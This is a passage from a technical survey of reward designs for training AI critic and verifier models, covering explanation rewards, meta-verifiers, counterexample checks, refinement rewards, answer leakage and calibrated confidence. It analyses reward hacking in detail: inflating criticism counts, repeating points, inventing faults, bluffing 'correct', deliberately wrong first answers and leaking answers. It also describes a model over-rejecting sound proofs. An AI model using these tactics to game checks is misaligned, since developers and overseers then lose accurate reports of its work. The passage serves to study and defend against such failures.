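To reward explanations, a developer needs a way to score thousands of them. Wang and colleagues compared several ways on 49 critiques that they had labelled right or wrong by hand. The simplest was to ask a model directly whether the critique was correct. The others gave the model a human critique of the same two answers and had it count the points in common, using either every point or only the main ones. Recall is the share of the human's points that the critic also made, precision is the share of the critic's points that the human also made, and F1 combines the two:

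F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives the number of critiques, out of 49, that each method classified correctly.

| Scoring model | No human critique | All points, recall | All points, F1 | Main points, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36 | 46 | 42 | 45 |
| GPT-5 mini | 24 | 40 | 38 | 42 |
| GPT-4o mini | 13 | 37 | 37 | 36 |

Without the human critique, GPT-5 mini did no better than chance. GPT-4o mini did much worse than chance, as a judge would if it approved almost everything and most of the critiques were bad. There are too few items for the difference between 45 and 46 to be meaningful, but all three models did better with the human critique.

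The team chose GPT-5 mini with F1 over the main points, partly because it cost $2 per million tokens against $15 for Gemini. It misclassified 7 of the 49 critiques, so the training signal was noisy from the start. The full reward for each output was

- −1 if the output had the wrong format
- 0 if the preference was wrong
- 1 + λ·m if the preference was right

where m is 1 if F1 is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the explanation bonus. This is a gate, a rule that pays one term only if another has reached a set level. Wang's team added it because a wrong preference almost always came with a flawed critique, so a bonus in those cases would mostly have rewarded scoring errors.

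Training with the bonus helped the critic pick the better answer. It raised a 7-billion-parameter model's mean score over seven test sets from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper reports a mean of 64.8% with the bonus, but its seven scores average 63.4%.) Giving the bonus without the gate produced a mean of 62.8%, so the gate added only 0.6 points. The gate may matter more in long runs, because without it the match with human critiques stalled or declined late in training.

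The critic trained with the bonus also had a wider vocabulary, using 4,436 different adjectives and verbs on the validation set, against 1,633 for the critic trained without it. It used words like "unusable" and "incorrect" more often, while the other critic relied on general praise such as "comprehensive" and "clear". Wang and colleagues then had an editing model rewrite answers, making only the changes suggested in the critiques. On a coding benchmark, 87.2% of the edited programs were correct with feedback from the critic trained with the bonus, against 82.3% with feedback from the other.

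Human critiques are expensive, and only 36,255 of the 164,062 training pairs had one. Giving the bonus only on those pairs worked worse than giving no bonus, which the team attributed to conflicting reward signals. They therefore trained a second model, MetaRM, to predict the reward from the prompt, the two answers and the critic's critique, and used its predictions on the pairs with no human critique. MetaRM had to keep learning during the run, because a version frozen at the start became steadily less accurate as the critic's writing changed.

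### Excessive and repeated faults

Recall with Gemini had classified the most critiques correctly in the 49-item test, and the team first tried recall as the reward. The critic learned to produce masses of criticisms, and its reward rose while its benchmark results got worse. Like the coverage reward described earlier, recall never falls when a critic adds another criticism. CriticGPT's designers could adjust critique length after training, but a recall reward pushes length up throughout training. The 49 critiques predated this training, so the test could not show how well recall would work once a model was optimising for it.

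F1 discourages extra criticisms, but the cut-off at 0.5 leaves room for some. If a critic matches all n of the human's main points and makes N main points in total, then

F1 = 2n / (N + n)

which is above 0.5 whenever N is less than 3n. The scoring prompt also says that if the human critique identifies a fatal error, only that error counts, so n is 1. A critic can then name the real error, invent a second serious one and still collect the whole bonus. It loses the bonus only when it invents two. Minor complaints do not enter the count at all, so a critic can add any number of those for free.

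In longer runs with F1 and MetaRM, Wang and colleagues saw a second hack, in which the critic repeated the same criticism over and over. Its outputs became extremely long, and its explanation reward rose while its verdicts got worse. The scoring model was presumably counting some repeats as new points, since repetition should not raise F1 if each distinct point is counted once. The team instructed the scoring model to check for repeated points first and give a score of zero if it found any. This should stop plain copying, though a critic that rewords its point each time would be harder to catch.

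### Invented faults and the meta-verifier

DeepSeekMath-V2's first verifier could earn full reward while inventing faults. Shao and colleagues closed this loophole in four steps:

1. Train a verifier with rewards for the output format and the score only.
2. Have mathematicians rate its written analyses 0, 0.5 or 1.
3. Train a meta-verifier on those ratings. It reads the problem, the proof and the analysis, lists what is wrong with the analysis and rates it. Its own reward depends on how close its rating is to the mathematician's.
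4. Continue training the verifier, with the meta-verifier's rating as an extra factor in the reward.

The new reward is a product:

R = R_format × R_score × R_meta

R_format is 1 if the output has the required form and 0 otherwise, R_score is the distance score described earlier, and R_meta is the meta-verifier's rating. The rating is 0 if every fault named in the analysis is invalid, 0.5 if only some are invalid, and 1 if all are valid. An analysis with only valid faults still gets 0.5 if it misstates something or its score does not fit the faults. These rules test whether the explanation is true and sufficient, but an analysis can get a rating of 1 for naming a real but lesser fault while missing the main one.

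Here is how the reward works out for a proof that deserves 0.5:

| Analysis | R_score | R_meta | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right score, all faults real | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right score, some faults invented | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Right score, all faults invented | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Score of 1, no faults named | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The third row is the old loophole, which used to earn 1 and now earns nothing. The last row shows a remaining problem. The meta-verifier is instructed to accept an analysis that finds no faults, even if the proof has obvious errors, and to leave the score term to penalize missed faults. A verifier that approves everything is therefore guaranteed half the reward on a proof with minor errors. Naming a fault earns more only if the expected rating is above 0.5, which could discourage the verifier from raising faults it is unsure about. Approving a fatally flawed proof earns nothing,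 so the problem is limited to smaller errors.

After the change, the average quality of the verifier's analyses on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. But the same meta-verifier supplied both the reward and this measurement. Any style of analysis that it overrates would raise both, so the increase may reflect explanations that suit this meta-verifier rather than better explanations. Blind ratings by mathematicians of analyses from before and after the change would help show which, but Shao and colleagues do not report any. The averages probably also make the verifier look better than it is, because an analysis that names no faults will normally receive a 1.

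The checker was not fully independent either. The final verifier was also trained on the meta-verification data and can do both jobs. When one model does both, it may miss an invented fault for the same reason that it invented the fault.

### The main fault and the trivial one

Proofs written by models often contain minor errors alongside the one that invalidates them. *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attempt to prove that the circle is the shortest curve enclosing a given area. Step 5 mixes up two sign conventions, which is easy to fix. The fatal error is in step 9, which treats the only candidate the calculation produced as the minimum without showing that a minimum exists. A critic that objects only to step 5 correctly rejects the proof and identifies a real error, but fixing that error would still leave the proof invalid.

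Kong and colleagues therefore asked experts to read past the first slip. The experts marked the first fatal error, any recoverable errors before it, and the reasons. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, then compared the verifier's output with these notes and assigned one of four rewards:

- 1.0 if the verifier found every relevant error and made no significant false claims, or correctly accepted a sound proof
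- 0.75 if it found the fatal error but missed lesser ones or added a few minor false claims
- 0.5 if it rejected a flawed proof for reasons that matched the expert's poorly
- 0 if its verdict was wrong

The reward compares the stated fault with the expert's, so it tests for the main fault more directly than DeepSeekMath-V2's does. But it also penalises invented faults less, since a right verdict with a wrong reason can still earn half the reward. The effect on training depends on the other samples in the group. Suppose four analyses of the same flawed proof earn 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0, where the 0.5 is for a right verdict with a wrong reason. That analysis is slightly below average, and GRPO gives it an advantage of −0.17. If the other three all approve the proof instead, the rewards are 0.5, 0, 0 and 0, and its advantage is +1.73, the same as a perfect analysis would have received in its place.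 So the reward reinforces invented reasons most on the hardest proofs, where no sample finds the real error. If that proof were fatally flawed, DeepSeekMath-V2's reward, which multiplies its component scores, would be zero for all four analyses, and the verifier would learn nothing from them.

Rewarding explanations also seemed to improve verdicts. On 94 held-out proofs, a verifier trained on verdicts alone rejected 67.3% of the flawed proofs and accepted 65.5% of the sound ones. A verifier trained with the explanation reward rejected 72.1% and accepted 66.1%. The base model's d′ was 0.75, compared with 0.85 after training on verdicts and 1.00 after training on explanations. The explanation reward therefore seems to have improved the verifier's ability to tell good proofs from bad, whereas several of the detection rewards had mostly moved the threshold. However, the test was small, and the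 two methods differed by fewer than five flawed proofs.

Scoring only the verdict also overstated how well general-purpose models performed. GPT-5.5, at its highest effort setting, scored 73.3 on flawed proofs when only the verdict counted and 55.1 when the explanation counted too. Even the second score is lenient, because it includes half credit for correct verdicts with bad reasons.

GPT-5.5 also rejected 95 sound proofs, and Kong and colleagues judged it too strict in 94 of those cases, where it treated conventional omissions and harmless choices of notation as serious errors. Nobody had trained it on this reward, so this was misjudgement and not reward hacking, but it shows how a critic could exploit a reward for true faults. Almost any proof leaves something out, so a critic can nearly always find an accurate but trivial complaint. A judge that checks only whether the fault exists will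 accept that complaint, so the judge also has to decide how much the fault matters.

### Explanations that a machine can check

Some explanations can be checked without a judge. If a critic says that a program has a bug and gives an input on which it fails, running the program on that input shows whether it does. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained models on this task. In one of their examples, a function should return the nth term of an arithmetic sequence, but someone has changed a 1 to a 2. On the input (1, 5, 2), the original returns 9 and the altered version returns 7, which proves that the altered version has a bug.

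Such a counterexample is true and sufficient for the verdict "buggy". It need not concern the main fault, since a crash on one odd input counts as much as a wrong answer on every ordinary one. The bigger difficulty is that passing tests doesn't prove a program correct. A reward that relies on tests has to accept a verdict of "correct" without proof whenever they find no bug, even if they missed one. The critic can then bluff by answering "correct" without checking.

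Suppose "correct" always pays b, a valid counterexample pays r, and a fraction p of the model's counterexamples are valid. On a buggy program, bluffing earns b and trying to prove the bug earns pr on average, so trying is better only if

pr/b > 1

One of the coding models, with 3 billion parameters, produced valid counterexamples in 73.5% of its attempts before reinforcement learning. At that rate, the reward for a valid counterexample would have to be at least 1.36 times the reward for answering "correct" to make trying worthwhile. Equal rewards would favour bluffing by answering "correct".

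Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule in seven settings, covering code, logic puzzles and school maths, where the bluff was to answer "I don't know". No run that started above the threshold ended in bluffing, although some that started just above it moved sharply towards bluffing before recovering. On code, honest verdicts fell almost to zero during this dip, so a developer who stopped early would have drawn the wrong conclusion. The dip happens because the model also learns from correct programs to answer "correct", and this effect fades only once it can recognise them.

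Below the threshold, the outcome depends on whether the model gets better at proving faults before bluffing crowds out its attempts. An experiment showed this by comparing a reward that checked each proof with a lottery that gave the same average reward at the start but ignored whether the proof was valid. In one set of logic-puzzle runs at pr/b = 0.95, all four models trained with the checker fell towards bluffing and then recovered, ending with honest verdicts on 68% to 85% of the relevant puzzles. All the lottery runs collapsed. Only the checker gives more reward as the proofs improve, so a developer can also start training with a high r and reduce it once p has risen.

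Too large a reward causes a different failure. At pr/b = 3, two coding models judged only 45% and 52% of correct programs to be correct. Calling a correct program buggy was never rewarded, but training pushed the models so strongly to call faulty programs buggy that they often did the same with correct ones. At pr/b = 2, this effect was small.

In logic-puzzle models that had collapsed into bluffing during training, a simple classifier fitted to the model's internal activations before that training could still identify the right answer. The models still had the information needed for an honest verdict, but training had changed how they used it. No check of the written explanation would reveal that change.

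### Who checks the checker

Outside cases like these, another model usually judges the explanation, and it can be wrong too. Adding a third model to check the judge doesn't solve this, because the third model can also be wrong.

The best reply is that checking a named fault is easier than finding one. In the algebra example, a judge only has to substitute −2 into the original equation to check the claim about step 4, while a critic looking for the fault has to go through every step without knowing whether there is an error. Shao and colleagues make this argument for proofs, and add that models need fewer examples to learn to check faults than to learn to find them.

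But this covers only the faults that the critic names, and some of those are hard to check. "The proof never shows that a minimum exists" is a claim about something missing, so a judge has to read the whole proof to confirm it. The reply also works less well for preferences, because a judge can't settle a question of tone or emphasis with a test like substituting −2. When Wang and colleagues asked models directly whether a critique was right, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 36 of 49 correctly and GPT-5 mini answered 24.

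An expert-written reference helps much more reliably. The judge that Kong and colleagues used, gpt-oss-120b, rejected only 38.7% of flawed proofs by itself. With an expert's notes to compare against, it agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time. So a fairly weak model can score explanations well if somebody has already found the faults, but the supply of expert notes then limits how much a critic can train on.

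In some fields, experts disagree. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked experienced researchers to rate model-written proposals for AI safety research. Agreement was only about 53% at first. It rose to 68% after the researchers discussed their differences in pairs and the team kept only ratings given with strong confidence. The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differ by at least two points out of five, and estimated human agreement on those pairs is 77%.

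In August 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preference on 60% of the pairs. Almost all the models that Baig and colleagues tested scored within two standard deviations of chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the leading models on general tests of agents. The benchmark is too small to rank models, because each score has a margin of error of about ten points.

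*TASTE* tests verdicts, not explanations, but a model that cannot tell which of two proposals experts prefer is unlikely to judge reliably whether a critic has found a proposal's main weakness. The test conditions may partly explain the poor results. A commenter on the *TASTE* announcement objected that neither the researchers nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. Fable 5 also did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how closely each addressed it.

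## Rewarding correction

A developer who has no reliable judge for critiques can score them by whether the actor's revised work is correct. If it is, the critique probably helped. This takes only an answer key or a set of tests. But the reward then depends on the actor as well as the critic, and a critic can earn it by approving everything or by doing the actor's work.

### The refinement loop

Training on refinement repeats these steps:

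1. The actor answers a problem.
2. The critic reads the problem and the answer and writes a critique.
3. The actor reads the critique and writes a revised answer.
4. A checker compares the revision with the answer key, or runs it if it is a program.
5. The critic gets a reward that depends on the result, and training updates the critic. The actor usually stays fixed.

In the algebra example, if the critic advises the actor to substitute both candidates into the original equation, the actor should arrive at 3 and the critic should earn its reward. The critic earns nothing if it advises the actor to change −2 to 2.

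Xi and colleagues compared three refinement rewards. R is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, y is the first answer, and y′ is the revision.

- Correctness of the revision pays R(y′).
- Change in correctness pays R(y′) − R(y), which is 1 for a repaired answer, −1 for a broken one and 0 otherwise.
- The correction reward pays 1.0 if a wrong answer becomes right, 0.2 if a right answer stays right and 0 if the revision is wrong.

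### Timid and aggressive critics

Suppose the actor is right 70% of the time. A silent critic approves everything, so no answer changes. An active critic objects to everything. It repairs 40% of the wrong answers but breaks 20% of the right ones. A selective critic gives the same advice as the active one, but only on wrong answers. The average rewards are:

| Reward | Silent critic | Active critic | Selective critic |
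|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness of the revision | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Change in correctness | 0 | −0.02 | 0.12 |
| Correction reward | 0.14 | 0.232 | 0.26 |

Out of 100 answers, the active critic repairs 12 and breaks 14, so the actor's accuracy falls slightly. The silent critic therefore scores higher than the active one under the first two rewards. Under the correction reward, the active critic scores much higher, because the penalty for breaking a right answer is only 0.2. The selective critic scores highest under all three rewards, but it has to identify which answers are wrong. A critic that can't do this has to use one of the other two policies.

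If an active critic repairs a share g of wrong answers and breaks a share d of right ones, objecting to everything beats approving everything when the actor's accuracy is below

g / (g + d)

In the example this is 0.4/0.6, or 67%. With the correction reward the limit becomes g / (g + 0.2d), or 91%. (This is the flagging threshold from the section on detection, with repair and damage rates in place of chosen payoffs.)

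Some of these differences disappear in training. For a given first answer, correctness and change in correctness differ by R(y), which the critique can't affect. If every critique in a group reviews the same answer, subtracting the group's average removes R(y), so the two rewards give identical advantages. GRPO would also cancel the 0.2 in the correction reward, as it does with detection payoffs, but RLOO, which Critique-RL used, keeps it.

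The critics that Xi and colleagues trained on school maths behaved roughly as the arithmetic predicts. Those rewarded for correctness or change in correctness became timid: they broke fewer right answers but hardly improved at repairing wrong ones. Those trained with the correction reward became aggressive, repairing more answers without breaking fewer. Xi and colleagues trace both habits to the one-sided improvement in verdicts described earlier. The 3-billion-parameter actor answered about two thirds of the test problems correctly. At that accuracy, objecting to everything raises the share of right answers after revision only if the share of wrong answers the critic repairs is more than about twice the share of right answers it breaks.

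The same reward should favour a bolder critic when the actor is usually wrong. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a code critic, CTRL, whose reward depended only on whether the revised program passed all its tests. The figures below compare CTRL with the same model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, before training. Repairs and breakages are percentages of all programs.

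| Benchmark | Passed at first | Repaired: untrained critic | Repaired: CTRL | Broken: untrained critic | Broken: CTRL | Passed after CTRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 7.9% | 2.3% | 4.7% | 1.8% | 0.9% | 11.8% |
| LiveCodeBench | 30.5% | 2.5% | 3.4% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 33.2% |
| MBPP+ | 77.8% | 3.5% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 1.4% | 78.8% |

CTRL broke fewer programs on every benchmark. It repaired twice as many on CodeContests, where the actor nearly always failed, and fewer on MBPP+, where the actor usually succeeded. The same trained critic produced all three rows, so this isn't a clean test of the formula, but the critic was more cautious where the formula predicts it would be.

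The refinement reward did little for CTRL's verdicts. Xie and colleagues first trained the critic to imitate critiques written with access to test results, which raised its average F1 on verdicts from 61.2 to 68.6. Reinforcement learning then added only half a point, with the score rising for one class of program and falling for the other, much as Xi's team saw in maths. Compared with the imitation-only critic, CTRL raised the CodeContests pass rate by 3.4 points, and nearly two thirds of that gain came from breaking fewer working programs.

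### Adding a reward for the verdict

*Critique-RL* deals with timidity and aggression by training verdicts first. Stage one uses only the verdict reward. In stage two, the reward is

R(y′) + β × [verdict right]

with a penalty for drifting from the stage-one model. The main text sets β to 0.2, but the appendix gives 0.9, which would make a right verdict worth almost as much as a right revision.

The table shows results on MATH, a set of competition problems. "CTRL" here means a baseline maths critic that Xi and colleagues trained with CTRL's method. Each critic was the same size as its actor.

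| Critic | 3B: right after revision | 3B: right verdicts | 7B: right after revision | 7B: right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | – | 45.7% | – |
| Imitation only | 44.2% | 66.5% | 51.8% | 67.6% |
| CTRL | 46.1% | 69.3% | 53.9% | 71.4% |
| Critique-RL | 48.6% | 82.8% | 58.4% | 85.2% |

The 3B actor gets 63.1% of the problems wrong, so a critic that called every answer faulty would be right 63.1% of the time. CTRL's critic is right 69.3% of the time, only about six points better, and Critique-RL's is right 82.8% of the time, about twenty points better. The effect on the final answers is much smaller, at 2.5 points, because an answer known to be wrong still has to be corrected.

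Xi and colleagues also removed parts of the method, again with the 3B models on MATH:

| Version | Right after revision | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 48.6% | 82.8% |
| No stage one | 47.6% | 79.7% |
| No stage two | 45.9% | 78.7% |
| No verdict reward or drift penalty in stage two | 47.3% | 77.7% |
| Change in correctness in stage two | 48.2% | 82.6% |
| Correction reward in stage two | 47.7% | 82.0% |

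With a verdict reward, final accuracy differs by less than a point among the three refinement rewards. This supports the view that timidity and aggression came mainly from poor verdicts. The table can't show whether two stages are better than other ways to combine the same terms. A later section discusses that question.

Good verdicts don't guarantee useful advice, though. In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) first trained a 14-billion-parameter critic by imitation. Its verdict accuracy on problems from the 2025 AIME, an American maths competition, rose from 51.8% to 80.6%, but the actor's accuracy after revision rose only from 14.5% to 15.0%. The critic often reached its verdict by shallow or faulty reasoning, and its suggestions were vague or just restated the problem.

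They then used reinforcement learning with a double reward:

R = [verdict right] + λ × (share of revisions that are right)

The second term counts only when the first answer was wrong and the critic flagged it. Approving a right answer therefore scores 1, flagging a wrong answer scores between 1 and 1 + λ, and a wrong verdict scores 0. With λ = 1, the silent critic from the earlier example would score 0.70, the active one 0.42 and the selective one 1.12. The selective critic's advantage is much larger than under a refinement reward alone.

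The share is calculated over eight revisions per critique, which makes the reward less dependent on luck. If a critique leads to a correct revision 40% of the time, a single revision scores 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.49. The average of eight has a standard deviation of 0.17. Because the revisions take a lot of compute, Tang and colleagues trained with λ = 0 for 600 steps and switched to λ = 1 for the last 300.

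They compared this schedule with one that kept λ at 0 throughout to isolate the effect of the refinement term. The figures are the actor's accuracy after revision, and both models are based on Qwen2.5-14B.

| Training | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 15.0% | 15.2% | 46.6% |
| Verdict reward throughout | 19.6% | 21.7% | 53.6% |
| Verdict reward, then both rewards | 21.2% | 23.0% | 55.7% |

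The verdict reward accounts for most of the improvement, and the refinement reward adds between 1.3 and 2.1 points. The actor revises only the answers the critic flags, so better verdicts help directly. The critic's reasoning also grew from about 500 tokens to 3,500 during training, so it may have been checking more thoroughly. With a stronger base model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the switch to both rewards changed the three scores by +1.2, −0.7 and −0.1 points. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so differences this small are weak evidence either way.

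### Different payments for different outcomes

Another approach sets a separate reward for each of the four possible outcomes. *ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses it to train an answering model to respond well to criticism. The criticism comes from fixed templates for objecting, asking for a check or agreeing, so *ReCrit* does not train a critic. *ProCrit* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does train one, to help decide whether a post with an image is sarcastic. The critic's reward also includes a linear term for the score it gives, which the next section covers.

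| First answer → revision | ReCrit | ProCrit |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong → right | 1.0 | 1 |
| Right → right | 0.6 | 0 |
| Right → wrong | −1.0 | −1 |
| Wrong → wrong | −0.1 | 0 |

Under ReCrit's rewards, a silent critic in the earlier example would score 0.39 and an active one 0.298. These rewards encourage more caution than rewarding correctness alone, because repairing a wrong answer gains 1.1 compared with leaving it alone, while breaking a right answer loses 1.6.

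*ReCrit* reports large gains over a reward for the final answer alone. With a 9-billion-parameter model, average accuracy after criticism on three science benchmarks was 45.4% before training and 45.0% with the final-answer reward. Separate rewards for the four outcomes raised it to 50.1%, and tuning their sizes raised it further to 51.2%. Giving more weight to the second answer in training brought it to 53.0%. The headline figure of 55.6% also includes a separate model that decides the final answer. Adding that model increased the share of questions on which a right answer became wrong, from 1.7% to 4.6%.

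A reward of 1.0 for correcting a wrong first answer but 0.6 for being right both times makes a new kind of reward hacking possible, because a model can gain by getting its first answer wrong on purpose. *ReCrit* applies most of the training update to the second answer, which weakens this incentive. First answers got slightly worse on all three benchmarks with the 4-billion-parameter model, by up to 3 points, but not with the larger model. There is therefore no clear sign of this hack.

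*ProCrit* rewards the critic only for an observed improvement, so that comments with no effect get nothing. With yes-or-no labels, this reward is exactly the change in correctness from draft to revision. But training compares critiques of the same draft, so the draft's correctness cancels out. The advantages, including that of a pointless comment on a right answer, are therefore the same as if every correct revision had been rewarded.

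Revision with the critic's feedback raised F1 on two of three benchmarks, from 81.1 to 83.1 and from 78.4 to 80.7. Training without the reward for improvement gave 82.6 and 79.4, so that term added 0.5 and 1.3 points. On the third benchmark, which comes from Reddit rather than Twitter, revision lowered F1 from 84.8 to 83.7. Sarcasm detection is also a poor test of advice because there are only two labels. Telling the actor that its answer is wrong reveals the right one, so a critic can get the full reward with an accurate verdict and no useful explanation.

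### Wasted advice and lucky revisions

A refinement reward also measures how well the actor uses feedback. If the actor in the algebra example reads good advice about step 4 but makes a new mistake while substituting, the critic earns no reward. Training then makes that good critique less likely if other critiques in the group happened to earn more.

Xie and colleagues found signs of this before they trained CTRL. They gave untrained critics the test results and paired these critics with actors of different sizes. With a 32-billion-parameter critic, the number of solved CodeContests problems rose by 50% for a 32B actor and fell by 11% for a 7B one. The evidence is thin. The percentage changes for the 7B actor are all multiples of a ninth, which suggests it solved only about nine problems to begin with, so the 11% fall could be a single problem.

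*Feedback Friction* (2025) reports more generally that language models struggle to make full use of feedback, even when the model giving the feedback can see the correct answer. One remedy is to train the actor too. Xi and colleagues used 12,000 examples to teach their actor to revise, then froze it. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) trains critics on preferences between revised answers but leaves the actors untrained, which it lists as a limitation. An actor that follows advice closely will also follow bad advice, so training the actor makes false alarms more harmful.

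The actor can also make a poor critic look useful by fixing its own mistakes on a second attempt. Xi and colleagues tested their critics with a stronger actor, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on university-level problems from TheoremQA. The actor initially answered 21.6% of the problems correctly. The CTRL critic judged only 21.3% of the answers correctly, about what it would score by approving everything, but the actor's accuracy still rose to 29.0% after revision. With Critique-RL's critic, which judged 51.1% correctly, the actor's accuracy rose to 30.4%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the second attempt itself.

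A second attempt doesn't always help. In *ProCrit*, revising without a critic lowered F1 from 81.1 to 75.9 on one benchmark. A good control is to send the actor the same uninformative message every time. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) includes such a control, a fixed message saying that the solution contains errors and needs redoing. If a refinement reward counted only improvement beyond what such a message achieves, a critic would not be rewarded for gains that come from the second attempt alone.

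### Writing out the answer

A critic can most reliably get a weak actor to the right answer by stating the answer, which is called answer leakage. A critique of the algebra solution could read "The answer is 3", and an actor that copied it would earn the critic full reward. Without an answer key, the critic must solve the problem itself, but a capable model often can.

Leakage does no harm to someone who only wants the right answer, but it makes the reward measure how well the critic solves problems rather than how well it explains mistakes. A critic that learns to leak is also little help with work it couldn't do itself, which is where people most need oversight models.

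*DeepCritic* (2025) reports direct evidence of leakage from a critic that had no refinement training, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The model was told to stop at the first wrong step, but it often carried on to the end and wrote out the correct answer. On MATH500, its critiques raised a 7B actor's accuracy from 74.0% to 80.0%, while critiques from a trained maths critic raised it to 77.2%. The trained critic was better at finding errors, with an average F1 of 67.1 against 63.4, so comparing only the revised answers would have ranked the two critics the wrong way round.

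Research on tutoring provides evidence that a reward can teach leakage. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7B tutor with GRPO on conversations with a simulated student. When rewarded only for the student's success after the conversation, the tutor gave away the solution in 89.5% of conversations, up from 29.3% before training. This reward has the same form as a refinement reward, with the student in the actor's place, although a tutor is not a critic.

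It is therefore reasonable to infer leakage in critics trained on refinement rewards, but this has not been established. Tang and colleagues filtered leaked solutions out of *RefCritic*'s starting data, but the reward they used afterwards has no term that penalizes leakage. Xi and colleagues had GPT-4o review 600 critiques that had led to successful repairs, and it rated 93.3% as high quality. This suggests that lucky repairs are rare, but a critique that contains the full solution could also get a high rating.

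The simplest defence is to remove the answer from the feedback before the actor reads it. *In-Place Feedback* (2025) masks any passage that reveals the correct answer, and *Feedback Friction* masks every form in which the answer might appear. Both still allow feedback to explain the reasoning. Masking works well for a number or a multiple-choice letter, but is harder to apply to a program, where the answer can be a few corrected lines.

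Developers can also test whether feedback contains the answer. *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives one model only the answer options for a question about an image, and gives another the options plus a hint. If the hint makes the right option easier to pick without the question or the image, it has leaked something. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead measures how much a solver relies on a hint. For each correct solution written with the hint, it compares the solution's probability with and without the hint. If ρ is the average logarithm of that ratio and p_h is the success rate with the hint, the success rate without it is at least

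p_h × e^(−ρ)

With a success rate of 80% and ρ = 0.1, the solver would succeed at least 72% of the time without the hint. With ρ = 1, that minimum drops to 29%. High reliance doesn't prove leakage, since a good hint can also point to a method the solver would rarely have tried.

A penalty in the reward reduces leakage, but students also improve less. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues subtracted a fixed amount whenever a judge model found that the tutor had leaked the solution or taught badly. With a penalty of 0.75, leakage fell from 89.5% to 10.6% of conversations, while the improvement in the student's success rate fell from 36.2 to 25.3 points. Some of the lost improvement had presumably come from copying leaked solutions. *PEARL* (2026) similarly scores leakage control as one of several tutoring skills.

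The hard cases are critiques that leave the actor almost nothing to do. For example, "Drop −2 and add up the solutions that remain" never mentions 3, so a mask wouldn't catch it. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) covers such cases with a gate that fails a tutor for giving the solution outright or making the remaining work trivial. A language model decides what counts as trivial, so the reward again depends on a judge of the feedback.

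## Rewarding calibrated confidence

If a critic states how sure it is, developers can decide after training how confident it must be before they act on a flag, and change that threshold when false alarms become more or less harmful. This works only if the stated confidence is accurate, so some rewards include a term that scores it. With a suitable scoring rule, the critic earns the highest expected score by reporting its actual confidence. But if the term is badly weighted, the model can learn to give wrong answers on purpose.

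### Calibrated but useless

When a calibrated model states 70% confidence, its verdicts are right 70% of the time, but a model can be calibrated without being able to tell faulty work from sound work. Suppose 30% of solutions are faulty. A critic that gives every solution a 30% chance of being faulty is perfectly calibrated but useless. A second critic gives a quarter of the solutions a 90% chance and the rest a 10% chance. If those figures are accurate, the second critic is also calibrated, and people can use its estimates to decide which solutions to check first.

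Researchers therefore use separate measures for the two qualities. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, usually ten, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. The first critic above has an ECE of zero, but its confidence can't be used to rank any solution above another.

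A critic can also have the opposite problem, where it distinguishes right answers from wrong ones but states poorly calibrated confidence. *When Are Finite-Sample Certificates Non-Vacuous for Verifier-Guided RLVR?* (2026) includes a small audit of a critic that judged answers from the same model. Its AUROC was 0.71, so it could somewhat distinguish right answers from wrong ones. But its mean squared error was 0.37, higher than the 0.25 it would have got by always stating the share of answers that were right as its confidence. The audit covered only 22 answers, so the exact figures mean little.

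A single outcome can't show that a stated confidence was wrong unless it was 0% or 100%. If a critic is 70% sure that a proof is faulty and the proof turns out to be sound, 70% may still have been the right confidence. Even over 100 verdicts at 70% confidence, the number of correct verdicts would have a standard deviation of about 4.6, so telling 70% from 75% takes several hundred verdicts. Yet reinforcement learning has to score each critique separately. The solution is a scoring rule that may be unfair in any one case but gives a model its highest average score when it reports its true probability.

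### The Brier and logarithmic scores

Let c be the stated confidence, and let y be 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score is the squared error:

(c − y)²

Lower is better, so a reward subtracts it. If the verdict has a probability p of being right, the average score is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term on the right is zero when c = p and positive otherwise, so reporting the true probability gives the lowest average penalty. This proves that the Brier score is proper. For a verdict with a 70% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.21 for reporting 70%, 0.25 for reporting 50%, and 0.30 for reporting 100%.

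The second term, p(1 − p), doesn't depend on the report. A critic can reduce it only by learning more about the work, so the Brier score also rewards distinguishing faulty work from sound work. In the example with 30% faulty solutions, the critic that always reports 30% averages 0.21, and the critic that reports 90% or 10% averages 0.09, although both are calibrated.

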